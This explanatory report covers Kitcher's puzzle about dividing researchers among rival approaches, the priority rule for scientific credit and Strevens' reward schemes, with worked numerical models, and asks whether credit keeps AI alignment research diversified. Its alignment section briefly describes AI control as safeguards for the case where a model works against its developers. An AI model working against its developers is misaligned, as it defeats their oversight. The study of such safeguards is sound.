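# The priority rule and the division of cognitive labor: whether credit for being first keeps alignment research diversified

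## Why a field needs rival approaches, and what the priority rule is

The division of cognitive labor is the way a scientific community spreads its researchers over rival approaches, meaning different methods, theories or research programmes aimed at the same goal. Philosophers and economists study it because the sensible choice for one researcher, usually to work on whatever looks most promising, can serve the community badly when everyone makes it. Hardly anyone assigns scientists to projects from above. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens grants that funders such as the US National Science Foundation steer people a little, but he thinks their power is minuscule compared with that of an imaginary superintendent of all science. So if a field keeps several approaches going, something other than a planner has to explain it.

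One candidate is the priority rule, the custom that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and anyone who makes it later gets little or none. This could encourage researchers to spread across approaches, because a newcomer to a crowded approach has a smaller chance of getting the credit.

### Kitcher's puzzle

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) began the modern discussion with an example from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry", which held that burning bodies combine with oxygen, had replaced it. If evidence decided the matter, the balance of evidence must have tipped at some moment between those dates. Kitcher imagines that this happened at noon on April 23, 1787. Just before noon, the evidence supports phlogiston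 to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. Lavoisier then performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures, and once the news has travelled, every rational chemist in Europe changes sides.

Each of these chemists followed the evidence, and none of them made a mistake. But the evidence favored their theory by only 0.51 to 0.49, and nobody ever worked on the other. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who could send scientists wherever they would do the most good. Such a ruler would call this a bad use of the workforce and would prefer that some of the chemists had been less clear-headed. Kitcher's puzzle is how a community he is willing to call irrational can consist entirely of rational members.

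Kitcher knows that his figures are a device. He argues that ranges would work as well as exact numbers, in reply to anyone who denies that evidence ever supports a theory to a precise degree. One can easily build a version in which the whole range for a theory lies below one half and the community would still want a few people working on it. He also doesn't think the balance has to be as delicate as it is in the story.

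Kitcher adds two cases from history. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston through the 1790s, when only a handful of chemists still did. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out so long. Kitcher does not dispute this, but says it was no bad thing for chemistry as a whole that somebody kept trying to make the old theory work. The other case is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous demonstrations that the forces needed to move continents would be impossibly large. A few geologists, most famously Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

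Kitcher's argument about continental drift does not rely on geologists' having accepted drift in the 1960s. If it was reasonable in 1930 to take either side, the community would have done better with a more equal division than it had. If the geophysical objections made drift implausible, the actual division looks about right, but then du Toit chose irrationally and geology benefited from it. Either way, individually reasonable choices do not produce the division one would want.

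The two cases make it plausible that a field can benefit from having a minority work on the weaker theory. They don't show how often a stubborn minority proves useful, because Kitcher picked them, and for each du Toit there are presumably many people who spent a career on an idea that failed. How large the minority should be depends on how much each approach gains from additional researchers.

There is also a respectable case for putting everyone on one approach. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, finds it in Kuhn, who thought the puzzle-solving that makes up most of science requires a community committed to one set of rules and standards. Viola contrasts Kuhn with the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that science has been and should be a contest between research programmes, and that the sooner the contest starts the better. Viola admits that the contrast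 is sketchy, since Kuhn also thought revolutions were good for science. It is useful mainly because Kitcher's position falls between the two. For Kitcher, a community with too few people to get the best out of even its strongest approach may do well to concentrate, while a large community working on a nearly saturated approach should divide. Diversity has no value in itself on this view, but it is worth having when the last person to join the favourite approach would have added more to another.

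### Believing a theory and working on it

One might hope to resolve the puzzle by noting that scientists need not work on the theory they believe. A chemist could accept on the afternoon of April 23 that Lavoisier was probably right and still spend the next year trying to repair the phlogiston theory. If so, all the chemists can believe the same thing while dividing their work between the rival theories, and the community cares only about that division.

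Kitcher accepts the distinction but does not think it is enough, because it allows a chemist to work on the less-supported phlogiston theory without giving her a reason to. Presumably she should believe the better-supported theory because she wants true beliefs. The same aim gives her a reason to work on that theory too, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs.

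A chemist who doubts the phlogiston theory may still have a reason to work on it once she considers what her colleagues are doing. If hundreds of them are already developing the new chemistry, one more will make little difference there, whereas a year of her work on phlogiston might decide whether that theory gets a fair trial. Kitcher distinguishes between a scientist's wanting to reach the truth herself and her wanting the community, including its future members, to reach it. Someone who cares mostly about the community's success might agree to work on a theory she considers inferior because somebody should.

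He does not expect this kind of altruism to help much, and calls it an even more "bloodless" ideal of rationality than the one historians of science had already attacked. I take his doubt to be a judgement about academic chemists rather than a theorem.

People who badly want a problem solved, no matter by whom, may find it less strange. Kitcher instead imagines a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize, and argues that under some conditions they divide their work better than the high-minded chemists do.

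### The priority rule

Science has something much like Kitcher's imagined prize. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1957, starting from the odd fact that otherwise dignified and reserved scientists would fight fiercely when someone else claimed the same discovery. According to Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Merton explained the fights by a shared sense of intellectual property. Scientists think the prestige of a discovery properly belongs to whoever made it first, so a rival's claim feels like theft.

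One of Merton's examples is the quarrel between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over who invented calculus. Newton worked out his version in the 1660s but kept it largely to himself. Leibniz developed his own in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society found for Newton, who was the Society's president and had a hand in the committee's report. Neither side proposed sharing the credit, although historians now think the two men invented it independently.

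These disputes are mainly over rewards other than money. Merton's list includes having one's name attached to a result, the Nobel Prize, election to an academy and the good opinion of later historians. Strevens adds a large office and the close attention of graduate students. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he breaks the rule into two parts. Rewards go only to achievement, so effort and talent earn nothing by themselves, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. A team that was a week from the same result therefore gets no more than a team that was nowhere near it. Strevens tied this rule to the division of labor, and he notes that Kitcher's paper never discusses it explicitly.

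More precisely, the priority rule rewards whoever is perceived to be first, as Romero notes in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017). He adds that since the twentieth century scientists have established priority through peer-reviewed publication, with more prestige for a better journal and more citations. Rubin and Schneider argue that prestige builds up as individual researchers credit whomever they first hear of in connection with a result, rather than being awarded by a central body. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but almost nobody noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists were ready to hear about it, and he got the credit.

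This makes little difference when everyone is watching a race, because the first to finish is also the first that people hear about. Rubin and Schneider accept that such races happen, but much ordinary research is not like that. In such research, the rule rewards being noticed first, which favours people with good connections as well as people who are quick.

### Two causes of herding

Strevens uses "herding" for any outcome in which one approach has far more researchers than it would under the split that gives the community its highest chance of success, however that outcome arises. Kitcher's chemists herd without paying any attention to each other, because they all read the same evidence in the same way. Real scientists are less uniform, and Viola reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's objection that if researchers disagree about which approach is most likely to work, their disagreement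 alone might spread them across approaches, even without ambition.

Disagreement among researchers might keep a field diverse if they made up their minds independently, but they often copy one another. Baddeley (2013), in *Herding, social influence and expert opinion*, argues that experts facing uncertainty fall back on rules of thumb, and that their beliefs then tend to match the prior opinions of others. Copying can be reasonable. Suppose two researchers have chosen approach A, and a third has a faint hunch in favour of B. She may conclude that her two colleagues probably know something she does not, and join them. A fourth then sees three people on A and does the same, although the third person's choice told him nothing new about A. More people join A without adding any information about it, and the useful disagreement Goldman describes is no longer visible.

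The other cause is reward. People may crowd into an approach because it offers jobs, grants and attentive readers, whatever they privately think of its prospects. After the financial crisis, critics of academic economics claimed that the profession's incentives encourage herding and discourage variety in theories and models, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *the methodology of systematic risk* reports. Fear of failure may have a similar effect, at least where failure would end a researcher's career. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, finds that communities herd when their members are reluctant to take research risks, and that in his models rewards for risk-taking have a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

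Credit acts on the second cause by changing what a researcher stands to gain from joining an approach, without changing her opinion of it. If only the first to finish wins a prize, each additional competitor lowers a researcher's chance of winning through the popular approach, and some people will leave for a less crowded one. This can also partly offset copying, since even a researcher who has talked herself into A must consider how many others are working on it, but it does not correct her mistake about A. Strevens concedes something close to this when he says that competition may limit the bias of scientists who favour a programme beyond its merits, but that some herding remains. Credit can also draw researchers to a crowded approach when recognition comes from having many colleagues who read and cite the work.

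### AI alignment research and the question it raises

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when the systems do not. Some look inside a model to learn how it reaches its outputs (interpretability), some look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check (scalable oversight), and others design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its developers (AI control). Many work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others work in universities, non-profit organisations such as Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They publish their results at machine-learning conferences and in journals, but also as preprints, on company blogs and on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, often without peer review.

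Kitcher's puzzle applies here because these approaches compete for the same people and nobody knows which will work, but it is much less clear that his remedy applies. Credit in alignment research is said to be diffuse, so that everyone on a successful approach shares the recognition, and each person's share does not shrink in proportion as more people join. If so, does the field have any incentive that steers people away from crowded approaches?

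This report first compares how a community should divide its researchers with how competition for credit would divide them. The two can differ, so the report then covers when such competition makes crowding worse. Structural biology, where researchers have measured what being first is worth, gives some idea of how strong the incentive is in practice. The next topics are how credit works in alignment research, what people who care chiefly about the mission will choose to work on, and how concentrated the field is. The report ends with what else could spread researchers out if credit doesn't.

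## Working out how researchers should be divided between approaches

To find out how large a minority should work on a weaker approach, Kitcher turns from theories to methods, where the algebra is easier. He imagines a "very important molecule" whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use crystallography, ruling out possible bonds with X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so every chemist uses it. But in Kitcher's story only model-building could have found the answer, so the chemists "are still working on the problem".

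Suppose there are N chemists, with n of them on crystallography and the other N − n on model-building. Each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success for any number of people working on it. Kitcher requires this chance to be zero when nobody works on the method, to rise as people join, and to level off at a ceiling, p₁ for crystallography and p₂ for model-building. The ceiling is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor. (He credits the philosopher Stephen Stich with an exception: if the work consists of watching sensitive animals, a crowd of observers may ruin it.)

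The community wants to maximize the chance that somebody finds the structure. This chance equals crystallography's chance of success plus model-building's, minus the chance that both succeed, which the sum would otherwise count twice. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so he can drop the last term. He also assumes that chemists can tell a right answer from a wrong one when they see it.

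### The best split

Kitcher's simpler return function is p(1 − exp(−kn)), where n is the number of people using a method, p is the highest chance of success the method can reach, and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success toward p. If the method can give an answer, exp(−kn) is the chance that all n people miss it. With k = 0.05, each new person reduces that chance by about 5% of its current value, so each person adds slightly less than the one before.

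The US Navy was using the same curve in the 1940s to plan searches for submarines. The curve arises because a ship that searches an area at random keeps crossing water it has already covered, so each further mile covers less new water (Engler 1970, *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*). Chemists who don't coordinate will likewise repeat some of each other's failures.

With this return function for both methods, the community's chance of success is

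p₁(1 − exp(−kn)) + p₂(1 − exp(−k(N − n))).

At the best split, moving one more person either way gains nothing, so the marginal contributions of the two methods must be equal:

p₁k exp(−kn) = p₂k exp(−k(N − n)).

Cancelling k and taking logarithms gives ln p₁ − kn = ln p₂ − kN + kn, and therefore

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Kitcher gives no figures, so suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k = 0.05. Then kN is 5, the difference between the logarithms is 0.51, and n is 5.51/0.1, or about 55. The best split is 55 crystallographers and 45 model-builders, which gives a 0.736 chance of finding the structure, compared with 0.497 if all 100 work on crystallography. In that case, the hundredth crystallographer adds less than 0.0002 to the chance, while the first model-builder would add almost 0.015.

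The weaker method gets almost half the people because the stronger method's lead doesn't depend on the size of the community. The formula can be written as n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, so crystallography's lead over model-building is (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k, or about ten people here. A community of 20 should divide 15 to 5, and one of 1,000 should divide 505 to 495. A higher ceiling is no reason to add people to a method that already has enough to get close to it.

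The exact split matters much less than having a second group at all. The table gives the chance of success for several splits of the 100 chemists, first with k = 0.05 and then with k = 0.005.

| Crystallographers | Model-builders | Chance with k = 0.05 | Chance with k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.197 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.612 | 0.196 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.718 | 0.189 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.736 | 0.181 |
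| 50 | 50 | 0.734 | 0.177 |

With k = 0.05, the first ten model-builders secure nearly half of the possible gain.

### When everyone should work on the same approach

With k = 0.005, the best choice is to put everyone on crystallography. Kitcher's condition for dividing the community is that ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. The left side is still 0.51, but kN is now 0.5, so even the hundredth crystallographer adds slightly more to the chance of success than the first model-builder would.

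The smaller k can be read as a shorter deadline. If each chemist has the same chance of a breakthrough every month, k is proportional to the number of months available, so a tenth of the time gives a tenth of k. This reading comes from search theory rather than from Kitcher, who assumes that the methods' relative chances are the same over any period. But it shows why counting the chemists on each method cannot establish herding. Putting all 100 on crystallography is herding if they have the full period, but it is the best split if they have only a tenth of it.

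Search theory also covers a case Kitcher leaves out, in which people can change methods along the way. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, works through a search for an object in one of two places. The best plan is to search only the more likely place until the effort reaches a threshold, then divide the remaining effort equally between the two. In the molecule example, all 100 chemists would work on crystallography for the first tenth of the period, and then half of them would move to model-building. Crystallography would receive about 55% of the total labor, as in Kitcher's formula.

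The switch comes then because a tenth of the period without success is enough evidence against crystallography to bring the odds between the methods from 0.5 against 0.3 to even. Dividing the chemists equally from then on keeps the odds even. So a young field may be right to put everyone on its most promising approach, provided some of them move later. The calculation ignores the difficulty of moving, which could be considerable for someone who has spent ten years learning crystallography.

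Kitcher's formula also gives both methods the same k. In Hong's example, a target is equally likely to be in either of two places, but one place takes twice as much effort to search as the other. A searcher with very little effort available should put all of it into the quick place, while one with a great deal should put nearly twice as much into the slow place as into the quick one. The best division of researchers may therefore put nobody on a slow approach in a small field and most people on it in a large one.

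The assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed makes division look better than it often is. Kitcher says that dropping it leads to qualitatively similar conclusions, and in this example that is true if the methods are independent. The best split then moves to about 58 and 42, but the chance of success is 0.611, so dividing the community gains only about half as much as before. If model-building can work only when crystallography can too, division gains nothing and the best allocation puts all 100 chemists on crystallography. A second approach is useful to the extent that it might succeed where the first one fails, so two approaches that rely on the same doubtful premise protect against failure less than two independent ones would.

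### Critical mass

In everything so far, the first person to join an approach contributes the most. Kitcher doubts that this is always realistic. An approach might achieve very little until it has enough people, then improve quickly, and then slow down again as it fills up. He represents this with an S-shaped return function,

p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / (kN)²,

which applies until n reaches kN and stays level at p from there on. Kitcher reuses the letter k, but it now has a different meaning. It is the fraction of the whole community that an approach needs to reach its ceiling, so a large k now means a slow approach.

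Let k be 0.4, so that either method needs 40 of the 100 chemists to reach its ceiling, and keep the ceilings at 0.5 and 0.3. Any split that gives each method at least 40 people reaches both ceilings, for a total chance of 0.8. If everyone works on crystallography, the chance is 0.5 and 60 of the chemists add nothing. Yet the first of them to switch to model-building raises the total by only 0.0006, while the twentieth adds about 0.011, roughly twenty times as much. This is the problem of critical mass. Model-building adds 0.3 to the total chance if 40 people work on it, but almost nothing if only one does. A planner can move 40 chemists together, but a chemist deciding alone may see no point in switching first.

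Whether to divide now depends on k, the share of the community that an approach needs to reach its ceiling. If k is below one half, the community can and should bring both methods to their ceilings. If k is between one half and one, it can bring only one method to its ceiling, but Kitcher shows that it should stop short of that. The last few people needed to bring crystallography to its ceiling add almost nothing there and would do more in a model-building group that already has some members. With k = 0.8, the best split is about 65 to 35. Once k reaches one, everyone should work on crystallography.

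Spreading out too early lowers the chance of success far more under this return function. Suppose a method needs 200 people to reach its ceiling and the community has only 100. If they all work on crystallography, they have a 0.25 chance of success, and an even split halves it to 0.125. In the earlier example with k = 0.005, an even split reduced the chance only from 0.197 to 0.177. Someone who wants a small field to diversify therefore needs some reason to think its approaches can get started with a handful of people.

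### Estimating the quantities for a real field

Working out the division requires the number of researchers, the ceilings, and some idea of how quickly each approach's chance of success rises as more people join it. The number of researchers is the easiest to find. Kitcher suggests estimating the ceilings from track records. If similar numbers of chemists have tried both methods on many other molecules, and crystallography has succeeded much more often, it probably has the better chance on this one too.

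Under the simpler return function, one could estimate k by asking how many people it would take to reach half of an approach's ceiling. That number is ln 2/k, so 14 people means k is about 0.05, and 139 means it is about 0.005. If one approach is twice as promising as another, everyone should join it only if the whole field is no larger than that number.

The shape of the return function is harder to settle. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that under some assumptions about how problems are distributed within an area, returns to research are approximately logarithmic, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. He offered this as a first approximation for a whole area of many problems, rather than for a single question that an approach either answers or doesn't. This distinction affects how researchers should be divided.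 If returns are logarithmic, each approach should get researchers in proportion to the value of its work, whatever the size of the field, and every approach with any value should get some.

People have tried to get such estimates from experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. *Expert Survey* scored an area's promise as its importance multiplied by its tractability, with tractability judged for a two-year effort costing $10 million. Each score is something like one point on a return function, but finding the best split requires the slope. For example, the specialists rated eight areas as very important but not tractable on that budget. A rating at a single budget can't show whether those areas are hopeless or are below critical mass and would respond well to $100 million.

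Experts may also be poor at judging which idea will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 human experts saw pairs of research ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. In natural-language processing they were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model fine-tuned for the task and able to look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model trained on past results reached 77.1% on a different set of pairs. Past results thus seem to contain information that experts fail to use. But both studies compared individual ideas on fixed benchmarks, and people might be better or worse at comparing whole research programmes.

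The formulas treat researchers as interchangeable, but their productivity may differ widely. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked US professors how much salary they would hypothetically give up for more research funding or less administration, and inferred from the answers how productive the professors believed they were. Even within narrow fields, the inferred productivity of a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 29 times that of one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues treat this spread as a plausible upper bound. If the true figure is anywhere near it, putting 55 people on one approach and 45 on another could divide the actual work very unevenly.

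### What the probabilities mean

Another objection is to giving an approach a 0.5 chance of success at all. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that such a number can't be a frequency, since a new project is only carried out once. They don't think it can be a chance built into the project either, because a project rests on either sound assumptions or faulty ones. The phlogiston chemists never had any chance of discovering how chemical reactions work, and the biologists who thought genes were made of DNA were right all along. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that any probability of success other than zero or one must be subjective, like the odds at which scientists would be willing to bet.

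This seems right, but a planner can still use the formula. A lost submarine is also in only one place, and the navy still has to decide where to look. Hong separates a plan's subjective chance of finding the object from its true chance, which depends on where the object actually is. For the molecule, 0.736 is an average over what the chemists don't know. The 55–45 split has a 0.936 chance of success if crystallography is the method that can work, 0.895 if model-building is, and zero if neither is. Putting everyone on crystallography raises the chance to 0.993 in the first case but lowers it to zero in the second. The plan with the best true chance puts everyone on the method that works, but as Hong notes of the equivalent search, one would have to know the answer already to carry it out.

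Muldoon and Weisberg's more damaging point is that subjective probabilities differ from person to person. Kitcher's model gives every scientist the same return functions, and they see no reason why a large community would agree on them, especially when an approach is new and has no record. (They also simulated communities whose members disagree.)

Kitcher had considered a related worry in 1990, that real scientists don't know these probabilities. He replied that the numbers idealise rough judgments scientists already make. They sense when too many or too few people are using a method, and they know when a method has little hope without a critical mass. Philosophers who study evidence idealise in the same way when they assign exact probabilities to theories. This is a fair defence of using numbers, but it doesn't explain why different scientists' rough judgments would match.

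How much a disagreement between scientists matters depends on what they disagree about. Suppose one chemist gives crystallography a ceiling of 0.5 and model-building 0.3, and a colleague reverses the figures. With k = 0.05, the first wants a 55–45 split and the second a 45–55 split, but by the first chemist's figures, the second's split lowers the chance of success only from 0.736 to 0.728. If they instead agree on the first chemist's ceilings but disagree about k, the one who thinks it is 0.05 wants to divide the community almost equally, and the one who thinks it is 0.005 wants everyone on crystallography. Muldoon and Weisberg think that past successes and failures could lead scientists to agree on which approach is likelier to work but still have different return functions. In a large field, agreeing on which approach is likelier to work matters less than agreeing on k.

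## Working out how credit for being first divides researchers

A planner who knew the return functions could send 55 chemists to crystallography and 45 to model-building. To see how close a community could get to this division without a planner, Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They work on the molecule only because they believe whoever finds its structure will win a coveted prize.

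### The prize lottery

Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of being the one who wins. Choosing a method is then like buying a ticket in a lottery that may not pay out at all. A chemist's chance of the prize is the chance that her method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. If n of the N chemists use crystallography, one of them gains by moving to model-building when

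p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n.

The left side has the extra 1 because she would be a model-builder herself after the move.

Kitcher gives no figures for this either, so this example uses the same 100 chemists, with k = 0.05 and ceilings of 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. If they all use crystallography, it has a 49.7% chance of success, and each of them has about a 0.50% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building would have a 1.46% chance, because nobody else would be using that method. Switching would nearly triple her chance of the prize, even though she still thinks crystallography is the better method.

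The high-minded chemists have no such reason to leave. Suppose each of them wants to be using the method that finds the answer, and knows how many colleagues are using each one. She then compares p₁(n) with p₂(N − n + 1), without dividing either by the number of chemists using that method. A method becomes more attractive to her as more people use it, because it is more likely to succeed. The chemists can even all end up on the weaker method. If 90 of them happen to start on model-building and 10 on crystallography, model-building has about a 0.30 chance of success and crystallography about 0.20, so the 10 crystallographers switch to model-building. Prize seekers would instead move from model-building to crystallography.

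Kitcher took the idea partly from the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, a parent who has sons can expect more grandchildren, so sons become more common until they no longer have an advantage. Similarly, the prize draws researchers to the less crowded method until both methods give each researcher the same chance of winning.

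### Where the switching stops

A split is stable if nobody would gain by switching alone. This requires two conditions, one for each direction. No crystallographer can improve her chance by becoming a model-builder,

p₁(n)/n ≥ p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1),

and no model-builder can improve hers by becoming a crystallographer,

p₂(N − n)/(N − n) ≥ p₁(n + 1)/(n + 1).

Kitcher calls a stable split attainable if the community will reach it from any starting point when researchers switch one at a time. Any other stable split will last if the community reaches it, but that may never happen.

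The table gives each chemist's chance of the prize at several splits.

| Crystallographers | Model-builders | Chance for each crystallographer | Chance for each model-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.50% | 1.46% for the first to arrive |
| 80 | 20 | 0.61% | 0.95% |
| 66 | 34 | 0.73% | 0.72% |
| 55 | 45 | 0.85% | 0.60% |

The switching stops at 66 to 34. Each crystallographer still has a slightly better chance than each model-builder, 0.730% against 0.721%, but if one more model-builder switched, there would be 67 crystallographers and each one's chance would fall to 0.720%. This split is also attainable, because each method becomes less rewarding with every person who joins it.

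With 66 crystallographers and 34 model-builders, the community has a 0.727 chance of finding the structure, compared with 0.736 under the best split and 0.497 under herding. Competition for the prize therefore captures about 96% of the gain over herding that a planner could achieve by dividing the community, even though no researcher wants it divided or needs to know the best split.

Even so, crystallography has 11 too many people. The 66th crystallographer has a 0.73% chance of the prize, but she adds only about 0.09% to the community's chance of success. Most of her chance of winning comes from cases where her colleagues would have found the structure anyway. As the 35th model-builder she would add 0.27%, but her own chance of the prize would fall. A chemist who cared only about the community's success would switch to model-building. The prize seeker stays because she responds to the average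 return on a method, whereas the best split depends on how much one more person adds.

### How the result changes with the size of the field and the odds

Kitcher's rule of thumb is that competition divides people roughly in proportion to the methods' ceilings, so crystallography gets p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them. Here that is 62 or 63 people, a little below the exact answer of 66. The rule requires both methods to be close to their ceilings at the stable split, but with 34 people, model-building is still some way short of its ceiling.

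In a community of 1,000 the rule is almost exact. Competition puts 625 people on crystallography and 375 on model-building, while the best split is 505 to 495. Crystallography has 120 people too many, but this does the community practically no harm because both methods have far more people than they need.

Competition for credit can fail to divide a small community at all. With 20 chemists, the best split is 15 to 5. But if all 20 use crystallography, each has a 1.58% chance of the prize, and the first to leave would have only 1.46%, so they all stay. The community's chance of success is then 0.316, slightly below the 0.330 it would have with the best split.

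Long shots are a more serious problem. Suppose model-building has a ceiling of 0.05 instead of 0.3, and there are 100 chemists again. The best split still gives it 27 people, which raises the community's chance of success from 0.497 to 0.524. But the first model-builder would have only a 0.24% chance of the prize, about half her chance as one of 100 crystallographers. Nobody will switch to model-building unless its ceiling is at least about 0.10, a fifth of crystallography's. Kitcher allows for this by requiring that the weaker method's ceiling not be too small. In a field where the alternatives are all long shots, the prize may do nothing to keep any of them going.

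### Critical mass and laboratory heads

In the model so far, the first person to try a neglected method has a better chance of success than anyone else. Under Kitcher's S-shaped return function, a method needs a critical mass of researchers before it is likely to succeed, so the first person to try it has almost no chance.

If k is 0.3 in that function, each method needs 30 of the 100 chemists to reach its ceiling. When everyone uses crystallography, its chance of success is 0.5, and each chemist has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model-building alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so no one switches. The concentration on crystallography is now stable, even though 70 of the chemists add nothing to the chance of success.

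Suppose instead that several chemists leave together. If five leave, each has a 0.44% chance, which is still worse than staying. If six leave, each has a 0.52% chance, which is better. A seventh chemist can then raise her chance from 0.53% to 0.59% by joining them, and each later arrival makes the move more attractive to the next until model-building gets crowded. The switching stops when there are 63 crystallographers and 37 model-builders. Both methods are then at their ceilings, and the community has a 0.8 chance of success instead of 0.5.

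A group of six is only just large enough. After the move, any one of them could raise their chance from 0.520% to 0.526% by going back alone. If one does so before a seventh arrives, the other five will want to follow. The group therefore needs someone who can keep it together after the move, in addition to someone who can get it to move.

Kitcher's example of such a person is the head of a laboratory. He compares laboratories to fiefdoms, in which the graduate students move when the local chief decides to switch. A head with 15 people could raise everyone's chance of the prize from 0.5% to 1.0% by moving them all to model-building. A laboratory of 30 people can bring the method to its ceiling alone. Some local autocracy can therefore make a community more flexible than it would be if each researcher chose independently.

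This is a good reason to want some people who can move a team, but they may not move it well. A team head who likes crystallography can keep 15 people there as easily as take them elsewhere. The argument also holds only if the students share in the prize, or at least have no choice.

A field gets stuck because a method needs a large critical mass, and a field with many researchers doesn't always have that problem. Kitcher says that the danger arises when the community is too big, which is true in his formula because a method there needs a fixed fraction of the community, so a larger community has to move a larger group. But a real method might need 30 people however many work in the field. A larger community then makes leaving easier, because the herd shares its prize among more people. With more than about 510 chemists, even a lone model-builder would have a better chance than a member of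 the herd.

The method everyone uses may also be the weaker one. If all 100 chemists started on model-building, each would have a 0.3% chance of the prize, and one who switched alone to crystallography would have only a 0.16% chance. The community would therefore stay on model-building, the weaker method, until at least two people switched together. Here the prize preserves even a bad division of labor if the field already had one.

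### Backing a theory early

Kitcher uses the same reasoning to answer his original puzzle about the phlogiston theory. Choosing between theories is harder to model, because a theory has to be true and its supporters also have to solve its outstanding problems. He assumes that one of the two theories is true, that supporters of a false theory never solve all its problems, and that each theory needs a minimum number of people to get a fair trial.

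He then compares putting everyone on the likelier theory with giving both a fair trial. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, and let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems once it has enough people. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, and putting everyone on the false one costs the same amount. A divided community that settles the question gains u₂, which is less than u₁, and one that fails to settle it gains nothing. Dividing is better when

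pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

In the phlogiston case, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a difference of only 0.02. Even if settling the question after a division is worth just half of u₁, the chemists should divide whenever a true theory has more than a 4% chance of overcoming its problems.

The prize in this case is to be remembered as an early champion of the theory that everyone later accepts. If each theory already has enough supporters for a fair trial, chemists who want that credit will divide in proportion to the probabilities, so 51 out of 100 will work on phlogiston and 49 on Lavoisier's chemistry. But in the original story everyone was working on phlogiston, so that condition wasn't met. Kitcher shows that ambition could have kept the chemists divided, but enough of them would first have had to switch to Lavoisier's chemistry to give it a fair trial.

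### What should earn the credit

Kitcher takes the prize as given. Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asks which scheme of rewards would spread researchers over research programmes in the way that most benefits society. He answers that the priority rule is especially suitable when a second success adds little to the first.

One scheme he considers, which he calls Marge, rewards each scientist according to her marginal contribution. Muldoon and Weisberg explain that a scientist under Marge works out how much she would add to a project's chance of success, then multiplies that by the total reward. When they simulated Marge with two projects that differed only in difficulty, everyone in a small community worked on the easier project. In a larger community, a minority worked on the harder one, and in a still larger community, a majority did.

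In the molecule example, the best split is the one where marginal contributions are equal, and Marge produces it, 55 to 45. This works only because Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. If they can succeed independently, Marge also rewards people for successes that society doesn't need.

Suppose the community is divided 55 to 45 between crystallography and model-building, which gives them a 0.47 and a 0.27 chance of success, respectively. One more crystallographer is useful only if model-building fails, which has a 0.73 chance, and one more model-builder only if crystallography fails, which has a 0.53 chance. Marge gives both full credit despite this difference, so it puts fewer people on the stronger method than the best split for independent methods does, about 58 to 42.

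The priority rule moves people in the right direction because it withholds credit from whoever finishes second. This hurts the model-builders more, since they have the stronger rival, so more people join the stronger programme than would if every programme earned credit for its expected benefit. As Romero describes the argument, the winner of a scientific race gets all the credit, which matches the winner's contribution because the second discovery adds nothing of value.

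How far the priority rule moves researchers depends on how a successful group divides its credit. Strevens leaves the form of the return function open, so the figures below use Kitcher's simpler function with the same 100 chemists. They are based on the assumptions that the methods succeed independently and that, if both succeed, either is equally likely to be first. The first row shows a scheme that rewards a group for reaching the goal, even if another group got there earlier. If each group divides its credit by marginal contribution, this scheme gives the same average reward as Marge.

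| Which groups get credit | Credit divided by marginal contribution | Credit divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| Every group that reaches the goal | 55–45, chance 0.611 | 66–34, chance 0.609 |
| Only the first group | 56–44, chance 0.611 | 71–29, chance 0.604 |

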